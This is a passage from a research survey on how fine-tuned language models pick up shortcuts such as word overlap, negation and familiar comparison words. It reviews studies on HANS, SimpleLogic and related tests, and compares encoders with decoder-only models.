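Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled text still contained information about order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in the right order. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance. A simple classifier using the shuffled model's vectors could tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence 65% to 72% of the time, compared with 80% to 82% for the normal model and about 50%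 for a model with no position information.

They also found tasks on which shuffling did more damage. WinoGrande requires a model to work out what a pronoun refers to, and its makers filtered out many easy cues. Accuracy on it fell from 62.9% to 55.7%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. On a reading task filtered in a similar way, F1 fell from 73.5 to 61.1. The small losses that Sinha and colleagues reported therefore depend partly on their choice of tests. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) later tested the same shuffled models on word analogies and found only slight differences from the normal model.

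### How easily a model can extract a feature

If the training data support both a cue and the correct rule, what decides which one a model uses? Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, propose that it depends on two quantities. One is how easily the model can extract the correct feature compared with the cue. The other is the share of training examples in which the cue is present but the correct feature is not:

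counterexample rate = examples with the cue alone / all training examples

To measure how hard a feature is to extract, they train a classifier to detect it, using successively larger blocks of examples. Before each new block, the classifier predicts the labels in it. If it gives the correct label a probability of p, that label costs −log₂ p bits. A label predicted with a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one predicted with 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits. The total is the feature's minimum description length, or MDL. A feature that the classifier learns quickly has a low MDL, so

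relative extractability = MDL(cue) / MDL(correct feature)

A higher ratio means the correct feature is easier to extract relative to the cue, so the model should need fewer counterexamples to stop using the cue.

Lovering and colleagues first tested this by training an older type of network on sequences of ten numbers. The cue was always the presence of the number 2. When the correct feature was the presence of the number 1, its MDL was 290 bits, slightly below the cue's 360. The network made no errors in this case once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. When the correct feature was that the first and last numbers match, its MDL was about 398,000 bits, and the network kept relying on the cue even when a large share of the training examples contradicted it.

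Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and other models to recognise grammatical sentences in 20 generated datasets. In one, the correct feature was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the cue was a singular noun just before the verb. Again, the models generally needed fewer counterexamples when the correct feature was easier to extract. The researchers write on their project page that they haven't established that this correlation is causal. They suggest changing extractability by training a model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, before fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the same measure to GPT-2 models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning and reports a similar bias.

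The account fits what happens on HANS. In MultiNLI, 261 training examples (about 0.07%) have complete word overlap but are not entailments. Overlap is easy to detect, and who did what to whom is presumably harder, so the account predicts that BERT will rely on overlap. It also predicts that more counterexamples will help, as they did in the experiment by Min and colleagues.

More recent work often calls a feature's reliability "predictivity" and its ease of extraction "availability". *Sometimes less is more* (2026) defines the predictivity of a feature f that takes positive or negative values as

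α = P(y = sign(f(x))),

the share of examples in which its sign matches the label y, which is 1 or −1. Researchers have no agreed definition of availability, because they disagree about what makes a feature simple.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses description length to explain why a model's preference can change as it gets more training data. An invented example shows the idea. Suppose a cue takes 100 bits to describe and its errors cost 0.1 bits per example, while the correct rule takes 1,000 bits and makes no errors. With n examples, the total costs are

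cue: 100 + 0.1n; correct rule: 1,000

The cue is cheaper up to 9,000 examples and the rule is cheaper beyond that.

This reasoning suggests why more questions of the same kind might not fix a dependence on familiar comparison words. A rule that picks the earlier date whenever a question contains "older" is never wrong in the training data, so more "older" questions would produce no errors for training to correct.

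### Fine-tuning and the overlap heuristic

A model may learn the overlap heuristic in pretraining or in fine-tuning. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa-large before and after fine-tuning. To get answers from the pretrained model, they put a blank between the premise and the hypothesis and compared the probabilities of "yes", "maybe" and "no" in the blank. They then fine-tuned the model in the same format. The table gives accuracy on MultiNLI and HANS, and F1 on Quora question pairs and their PAWS counterpart.

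| Fine-tuning | MultiNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| 512 examples per label | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 |
| 512 examples per label, with a penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 |

Fine-tuning greatly raised scores on the ordinary test sets but lowered them on the harder ones. The drop was largest on the HANS items with lexical overlap. Median accuracy fell below 10% where overlap suggests the wrong label and rose to 100% where it suggests the right one. The pretrained model relied less on overlap, but its 62.6% accuracy on HANS was only modestly above chance.

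The small training sets probably contributed. With three labels, each contained 1,536 MultiNLI examples. At the full dataset's rates, a sample that size would contain about nine pairs with complete overlap, only one of them a counterexample.

The penalty in the last row discourages the model from moving far from its pretrained weights. If θᵢ is a weight during fine-tuning and θᵢ* its pretrained value, the model minimises

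α × (ordinary loss) + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here α balances the two terms and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS but only about a third of the loss on PAWS. Freezing the lower 18 layers raised the HANS score slightly more, to 61.6%, but lowered MultiNLI accuracy to 76.5%. These results are good evidence that changes to the pretrained weights during fine-tuning cause much of the reliance on overlap, at least when the training set is small.

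### Attention heads that track repeated words

*The Heuristic Core* traced the heuristic to particular attention heads in a BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI. It switched off many of the heads while keeping the model's predictions on ordinary data as close as possible to the originals. It repeated this 12 times with different random seeds, so each run could keep a different set of heads.

When the target was to remove half of the heads and feed-forward layers, the reduced models stayed within about three points of the full model on MultiNLI. Their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2% on one kind of HANS item, where a sentence follows "if". With 70% removed, they still scored 74% to 76% on MultiNLI but failed almost completely on the HANS items where the heuristic is wrong. BERT therefore needs few of its heads for most of its MultiNLI accuracy, but those few aren't enough for it to apply the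 correct rule.

Nine heads survived in every reduced model. BERT-base has 144 heads, and if each run had kept 30% of them at random, the expected number surviving all 12 runs would be

144 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.00008,

so the overlap isn't chance. Four of the nine link words that appear in both the premise and the hypothesis. Others mostly look at neighbouring tokens or at the marker between the sentences.

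The reduced models from just before BERT began to improve on HANS already contained the same nine heads. As BERT improved, it took more heads to match its performance on HANS. This is evidence against the idea that a separate rule-following network within BERT eventually replaces the heuristic one. BERT seems to learn the simple features early and later add the heads that build on them.

### Model size and training length

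Longer fine-tuning gives a model more time to add such heads, and a larger model has more of them. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) compared models of two sizes after one and six passes through the MultiNLI training data. The table gives median percentage accuracy over six runs. The HANS columns cover only the lexical overlap items, and the last column is the average of the two before it.

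| Model | Passes | MultiNLI | HANS, overlap right | HANS, overlap wrong | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
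| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

Longer training raised MultiNLI accuracy by at most 1.5 points, but it raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy from 9.7% to 76.8% on items where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. Stopping when MultiNLI accuracy levelled off would have left a much less reliable model.

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on lexical overlap by subtracting a model's score on items where overlap suggests the wrong answer from its score on items where it suggests the right one. For BERT-base, this difference fell from 93.7 points to 18.5, but the average score over the two kinds of item rose by only about two points, to 52.8%. BERT-base mostly just answered "entailment" less often, and its average score stayed close to chance. RoBERTa-base really did improve, because it kept nearly all its correct answers on the items where overlap suggests the right answer.

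The benefits also varied by task. On PAWS, six passes raised RoBERTa-large's score from 19.0% to only 23.9% on the pairs where overlap misleads. Bandel and colleagues also wrote 365 questions, each paired with a passage that shares many of its words, and the model had to judge whether the passage contained an answer. On these, ELECTRA-large scored about 18 points higher than ELECTRA-base where overlap misleads, while longer training added only about one point for either model.

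These results help to interpret the damage that Utama and colleagues found. RoBERTa-large scored below 10% on misleading overlap items after fine-tuning on 1,536 examples, but 81.4% after one pass through all of MultiNLI. The comparison is rough because the two studies fine-tuned the model in different formats. Still, the pattern matches the description-length account's prediction that a model relies on the heuristic when counterexamples are scarce and relies on it less as they accumulate.

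Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models owe their advantage to pretraining. They compared the pretrained models' perplexity on unseen sentences, which is lower when a model predicts the words better. On common kinds of sentence, the large models' perplexity was only 4% to 8% lower than the base models'. On unusual sentences, it was 15% lower for BERT and 33% lower for RoBERTa. A model that handles rare text better may also learn more from rare counterexamples, but nobody tested this by changing that ability and measuring the effect on HANS.

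### Memorising and calculating in one network

A model that memorises may also have learned the operation. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small decoder-only models to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5% of the training problems. For example, 3012 + 2473 might be labelled 7143 instead of 5485. No rule of addition gives such a label, so a model can reproduce it only by memorising it.

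At first, the model gave the correct sum even for the mislabelled problems. After 4,000 training steps, it did so for nearly 100% of them, although it had never seen those sums as labels. It memorised the wrong answers only later, and it continued to solve new problems correctly. Du and colleagues then read off the top-scoring answer at each layer of the trained model for the mislabelled problems. At the third of the four layers, the first digit of the correct sum scored highest about half of the time. By the last layer, the memorised digit had replaced it in almost all cases.

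Another task required combining two facts. If Drew is Adam's mentor and has a crush on Helen, the answer to "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" is "Helen". The model again memorised wrong answers to some of the questions. Removing the information about Drew from the model's vectors made it less likely to give the memorised answer, even though that answer doesn't logically require knowing about Drew, so the model was using part of its reasoning to retrieve what it had memorised.

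Memorising and reasoning can therefore coexist in these small models. The result doesn't carry over directly to lexical patterns, because Du and colleagues studied the memorisation of random errors in individual examples. A random error affects one problem, whereas a link between "older" and the smaller date works for thousands of questions. Du and colleagues also distinguish harmless memorisation of wrong labels from misleading correlations, which can badly damage performance on new kinds of data.

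### Interventions and correlations

The best-supported cause is a shortage of counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. When several teams added counterexamples, the models relied less on the cue, and balancing the number of rules in logic problems also improved generalisation. Changing only the length of fine-tuning, or adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, also altered how much models relied on overlap. Removing attention heads shows which ones a trained BERT uses, but not why training produced them.

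The interventions on invented facts and word order show that the content of the pretraining text affects what a model can do later. Warstadt and colleagues' experiments are evidence that the amount of text also matters, though the role of model size is somewhat uncertain. Tracking RoBERTa's skills during pretraining gives weaker evidence about causes, because everything the model has learned changes together.

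Extractability has so far been a good predictor in language models, but it is not a proven cause. The evidence on size is stronger, but still short of proof. BERT-base and BERT-large had the same kind of pretraining, so comparing them comes close to an experiment on size, but the explanation based on rare sentences rests only on a correlation.

None of these interventions used phrases like "more junior". A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of the same encoder on equal numbers of comparison questions, one set with 6 different comparison words and the other with 60, and then test both copies on words absent from both sets. Repeating this with encoders pretrained on different amounts of text would show whether more pretraining can make up for a narrow vocabulary in fine-tuning.

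## Comparing encoders with decoder-only models on the same tests

Most of the models that failed the earlier tests were encoders, which leaves open whether decoder-only models share the weakness. In December 2025, Roy and colleagues argued in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* that fine-tuned encoders generalise better on logic problems than all but the largest decoder-only models. Their scores only partly support this, and other studies find that fine-tuned decoder-only models learn the same kinds of cues as BERT.

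### Longer proofs and random characters

Roy and colleagues wrote their own generator for SimpleLogic, the if-then problems on which BERT failed when the sampling method changed. Their training set has 40,000 problems, 5,000 at each proof depth from 0 to 7. Two test sets cover depths 0 to 11, so a third of the test problems need longer proofs than any in training. One test set uses ordinary adjectives such as "kind", and the other replaces them with random characters, so a fact might read "Batman is a#d}".

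The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base and Qwen3-1.7B, a decoder-only model with about 15 times as many parameters. They also fine-tuned BART-base and Flan-T5-base, which combine an encoder with a decoder. Larger models received the problems in a prompt, without fine-tuning. The table gives the 2025 accuracies.

| Model | Method | Ordinary words | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Fine-tuning | 71% | 61% |
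| BART-base | Fine-tuning | 74% | 55% |
| Flan-T5-base | Fine-tuning | 76% | 54% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Fine-tuning | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompt | 64% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Prompt | 93% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | Prompt | 100% | 100% |

With ordinary words, BERT did slightly worse than Qwen3. On proofs longer than any in training, BERT averaged 57% and Qwen3 58%. BERT's lead on random characters came mainly from the shorter proofs, where it averaged 66% and Qwen3 56%. Both models scored close to chance on the longer proofs.

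The scoring also put Qwen3 at a disadvantage. BERT's output layer always produces one of the two labels, but Qwen3 writes its answer as text, and the roughly 8% of its answers that matched neither label were counted as wrong. At depth 3 with ordinary words, the published precision and recall imply that 27 of Qwen3's 300 answers matched neither label. It got 252 of the other 273 right, or 92%, compared with 80% for BERT. Over the whole test, excluding the answers that matched neither label, Qwen3's accuracy was about 80% with ordinary words and 57% with random characters. BERT's accuracy was nine points lower than that with ordinary words and four points higher with random characters.

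Roy and colleagues also compare the models by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true problem than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. With ordinary words BERT reached 0.76 and Qwen3 only 0.50, while on random characters both reached 0.60. The 0.50 is hard to reconcile with Qwen3's own answers, since it recognised 72% of the true problems and 75% of the false ones. Suppose it answered "true" whenever its score passed some threshold. Then 72% of the true problems scored above the threshold and 75% of the false ones below it, so the AUROC would have to be at least

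0.72 × 0.75 = 0.54.

The scores behind the AUROC can't be the ones that decided the answers, and BERT's large lead on this measure is therefore doubtful.

Neither model seems to have learned the task well, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of what either architecture could learn with better training. BERT scored 65% at depth 1 and 80% at depth 3, although a model that chained rules would do better with one step than with three. Zhang and colleagues' BERT scored above 95% on problems like its training data, but they used at least eight times as many training problems per depth.

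### The large prompted models

GPT-5's perfect scores alone are not evidence about architecture. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's design, though Roy and colleagues presume that it is decoder-only. GPT-5 is also far larger than BERT and could use thousands of tokens to reason before answering. Roy and colleagues estimate that it needed about 91 hours for a test set that BERT finished in ten minutes. The test sets also seem to differ, because the prompted models' scores on random characters are multiples of half a percent at each depth, which fits 200 problems per depth rather than the 300 that the fine-tuned models received.

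Claude's drop from 93% to 65% may come from failed calls to the model rather than from a greater dependence on lexical patterns than BERT's. When a call still failed after five retries, Roy and colleagues recorded the answer as "false". Every correct answer at depth 0 is "true", so any failed call there counted as an error, and Claude scored only 44.5%. Reasoning errors should become more common as proofs get longer, but Claude correctly labelled almost the same share of true problems at depth 7.

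Suppose that 54% of the calls failed and that Claude otherwise did as well as it had with ordinary words, where it recognised 97% of the true problems and 88% of the false ones. The expected scores are

true problems: 0.46 × 97% ≈ 45%

false problems: 54% + 0.46 × 88% ≈ 94%

The reported figures are 45% and 90%, so failed calls could explain nearly the whole drop. Claude may also have misread strings full of brackets and punctuation.

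### What BERT's ten-point loss means

Because every depth-0 answer is "true", a model that always answered "true" would score about 53% with ordinary words and 54% with random characters. BERT beat that baseline by 18 percentage points with ordinary words and by 7 with random characters, so its margin over the baseline fell by more than half.

To solve these problems, BERT has to recognise a word when it comes up again in another rule, and it seems to have done this less well with unfamiliar strings. Its accuracy fell only from 89% to 86% on true problems but from 51% to 31% on false ones, where it became much worse at detecting that a rule's condition was missing. The loss doesn't show that BERT had tied particular adjectives to particular answers, since no adjective in these problems is a clue to the label.

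Tokenisation may account for part of this. BERT splits a string like "a#d}" into several tokens, so the input gets longer and the model has to match sequences of tokens instead of single ones. A test with ordinary adjectives that never occur in training would keep the number of tokens per word and the input length about the same.

The fine-tuned Qwen3 lost even more, 20 points, and left-to-right reading can't be the whole reason. A Qwen3 model that Roy and colleagues prompted without fine-tuning lost only 4 points, from 65% to 61%, and GPT-4.1 lost none. The prompted models' scores had less room to drop, but these results suggest that fine-tuning on one narrow set of words caused some of the fine-tuned model's loss.

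### Changing only the direction of reading

Roy and colleagues expect encoders to do better because the evidence in a logic problem is spread throughout the text. In a decoder-only model, a token near the start of the problem can't attend to a rule near the end. Comparing BERT with Qwen3 can't test this idea because they differ in too many other ways, but an experimenter can change the reading direction within a single model design.

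Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small eight-layer decoders from scratch on rule-priority SimpleLogic problems and tested them on label-priority ones, the same change in sampling on which BERT had failed. In some versions, every token of the problem could attend to every other token, as in an encoder, but the model still generated the answer left to right.

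They trained models with all 16 combinations of four changes and compared the average score with and without each change. The table shows the effect of three of the changes, in percentage points, when the model had to answer without writing out any steps.

| Change | Depth up to 6 | Depth 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the problem in both directions | 8.4 ± 7.1 | 2.8 ± 2.5 |
| Training on written-out proofs as well as answers | 18.9 ± 8.4 | 5.3 ± 4.6 |
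| Adding near-identical problems with opposite labels, alongside written-out proofs | 7.1 ± 3.0 | 9.2 ± 2.3 |

Reading in both directions helped, which supports Roy and colleagues' reasoning, but how much it helped is very uncertain. At the shallower depths, training on written-out proofs helped more than twice as much.

The near-identical problems weaken the link between the label and the statistical features that BERT exploited. Adding them to the original data reduced the label's correlation with the number of rules from 0.28 to 0.02, and its correlation with the number of times the query appeared from 0.43 to 0.08. Without the written-out proofs, however, the new problems made no clear difference at shallow depths (−0.6 ± 7.8). Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that relies entirely on shortcuts has nothing left to learn from once the shortcuts are gone.

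As the number of layers increased from 8 to 128, direct answers became as accurate as answers that followed a written proof, as long as the problems were no deeper than those in training. These are toy models, and each token came with a label for its role, such as "rule" or "conclusion", so they had less to infer than BERT does.

### Pairs of models trained on the same text

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) released Ettin, a set of paired encoders and decoders pretrained on ordinary language, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The models in each pair are the same size and are trained on the same tokens, about two trillion, in the same order. They differ only in reading direction and in what they are trained to predict, which is masked words for the encoder and the next token for the decoder.

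On MultiNLI, the encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2% and the decoder with 400 million scored 88.2%. Weller and colleagues also trained the decoders to fill in masked words on another 50 billion tokens, but a 400-million-parameter encoder still beat a 1-billion-parameter decoder trained this way. Decoders did better on average at text-generation tasks.

The order of training may matter too. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that, with 100 billion tokens, training a model left to right first and then on masked words works better than training on masked words alone. Weller and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of text. A masked model needs more text to catch up because it learns only from the tokens it has to fill in, while a left-to-right model learns from every token.

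Newer encoders also score higher than BERT on ordinary tests. In one comparison on MultiNLI, BERT-large scored 86.3%. The large version of ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign that accepts much longer input, scored 90.8%, and the Ettin encoder of similar size scored 91.3%.

We can't tell from these gains whether the newer encoders would handle "more junior" or "less old". BERT models with nearly identical MultiNLI scores can differ by tens of points on HANS, and Weller and colleagues' main results don't include HANS or a test of unseen comparison words. The Ettin pairs would suit such a test well, because a difference between an encoder and its twin could not come from the pretraining text.

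Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, fine-tuned ModernBERT and DeBERTa-v3 on generated logic problems, but varied the training data rather than the wording of the test. On the deduction test FLD×2, the encoders scored one or two points higher when trained on the researchers' problems than on the test's official training data. The mixture of rules and proof shapes mattered more than proof length.

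### Fine-tuned models on older challenge sets

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (the lead author is not the Gupta of the study on tables). They fine-tuned 19 models: four encoders from the RoBERTa and DeBERTa families, ten decoder-only models with up to 13 billion parameters, and five versions of T5. They took their tests from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022.

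Many out-of-distribution tests had become easy. For 14 pairs of training set and out-of-distribution test set, at least one model scored above 90% on the ordinary test and no more than three points lower on the out-of-distribution one. Challenge sets, which researchers write to expose a particular weakness, remained hard. The next table gives the best score by any model with at least 85% on its ordinary test.

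| Challenge set | What makes it hard | Best score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | Hypothesis reuses the premise's words | 98.9% |
| HANS, constituent | Hypothesis is a unit of the premise | 71.2% |
| HANS, subsequence | Hypothesis is a run of words from the premise | 70.3% |
| PAWS, Quora version | Similar words, often different meanings | 50.9% |
| Quoref | Answer depends on coreference | 64.1 (F1) |

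The paper also gives 98.9% as the best score on HANS as a whole. That can't be right if the three parts count equally, because even a model with the best score on every part would average only 80.1%.

These are the best scores across all three architectures, so switching from an encoder to a decoder-only model did not remove the weaknesses. But the scores don't show which architecture is better, because the models also differ in size and pretraining. Encoders also vary greatly. The BERT-base that Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned in 2026 got about 10% of the lexical overlap items right where the heuristic gives the wrong answer and nearly all of them right where it gives the correct one, or about 54% overall. The best training method they tried for reducing such shortcuts raised the 10% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs.

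In one of the 2023 experiments, Gupta and colleagues trained the largest T5 on WANLI, a higher-quality NLI dataset, and the model no longer did markedly worse on any part of HANS than on its ordinary test. However, it scored only 78.3% on that test, which left less room for a gap.

They also ran the 53 CheckList tests for duplicate questions, which include "more optimistic" and "less pessimistic". Every model scored above 89% on ordinary question pairs, but none scored above 95% on even 45% of the CheckList tests. On seven of the tests, no model scored above 60%. Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off.

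Encoders can also be more fragile than generative models. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) compares models that detect events in Bangla news. The encoders scored higher on clean text but lost more than the generative models when the text contained spelling or speech-recognition errors. The encoder XLM-R large lost 11.4 points on average. Training on a mixture of clean and noisy text narrowed the gap considerably, which again suggests that the range of the training data matters at least as much as the model's design.

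### Memory and reasoning scores at chance level

Caiado and Hahsler (2026) seem to directly compare memory with reasoning in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*. They tested 19 encoders and decoder-only models with up to about 355 million parameters, keeping dropout on while the models answered. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network and normally runs only during training.

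| Family | "Memory" accuracy | "Reasoning" accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders | 78.2% | 49.6% | 28.6 points |
| Decoder-only models | 82.2% | 47.9% | 34.4 points |

Caiado and Hahsler conclude that both families favour memory over reasoning. But each task has two equally common labels, so guessing scores 50%, and both families scored at chance on the reasoning task. The gap between each family's memory and reasoning scores therefore measures how far it got above chance on the memory task, not how well it reasons. Strong dropout barely affected the reasoning scores because they were already at chance.

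The memory and reasoning tasks aren't comparable. The memory task pairs a SQuAD question and the first 200 characters of its passage with either the correct answer or an answer to another question. A model can reject many of the wrong answers without remembering anything, because they are the wrong type, such as a date in reply to a "who" question. The reasoning task uses HellaSwag, where the model judges whether a sentence plausibly continues a description of an everyday event. The wrong continuations belong to the same scene as the right one, so they are much harder to spot. With only 400 training examples per task, small models might well learn the memory task but not the reasoning task.

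### Changed rules and wording in larger models

Researchers have also tested large decoder-only models with altered rules. In 2023, *Reasoning or Reciting?*, the study with sums in base 9, found that GPT-4 and other models of the time often did better than chance under unusual rules but consistently worse than under the usual ones.

Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which a model has to work out how to restack blocks, gave an even starker result. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the objects and actions renamed. Juran and colleagues checked that the two versions have the same plan lengths, required actions and number of possible plans. Yet models from before OpenAI's o1 (2024), none of which were encoders, fell from as much as 62.6% on the ordinary version to under 5% on the renamed one.

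Juran and colleagues tested a much smaller change on current models. FLD×2 words most of its general rules with "some", "somebody" or "something", as in "Some man is unplanned if the one is a kind of a shadowed", and models tend to treat these as claims about one particular thing. The researchers changed only the quantifier, for example from "something" to "everything", in 161 problems and gave each version to the models three times. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 59% to 66%, and that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 58% to 63%. Both gains are of borderline statistical significance. The original wording is also ambiguous, so a competent reader might misread it too.

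They then wrote unambiguously worded problems in which every proof must include a known number of steps. The next table shows accuracy on the problems where the premises either prove or contradict the hypothesis.

| Model | 1–3 steps | 4–7 steps | 8–12 steps | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |

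On the longest proofs, the best decoder-only model scored 87 points higher than the worst. A gap that large within one architecture makes it hard to attribute such failures to reading direction. When gpt-oss-120b failed, it usually answered that the premises were not enough to decide the question. In every case the researchers traced by hand, the premise it called missing was in the text.

Small decoder-only models also learn shortcuts in fine-tuning. Juran and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on problems that require many steps, which at first seemed to train it better than problems that require few. Most of the gain came from a negation shortcut similar to BERT's reliance on "not", because negated hypotheses were more often contradictions in the many-step set. Once they balanced negation in both sets, 14 training runs showed no clear difference between the sets in how well the model told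 entailments from contradictions.

Models trained on problems that list every fact about a small artificial world also began to treat anything unstated as false, even in ordinary text that leaves the matter open. Hiding some of the facts during training fixed this. But when the researchers removed a premise that the proof needed, the fine-tuned models kept answering that the conclusion followed, regardless of the mixture of training data. RoBERTa had made a similar error when a necessary row was removed from a table.
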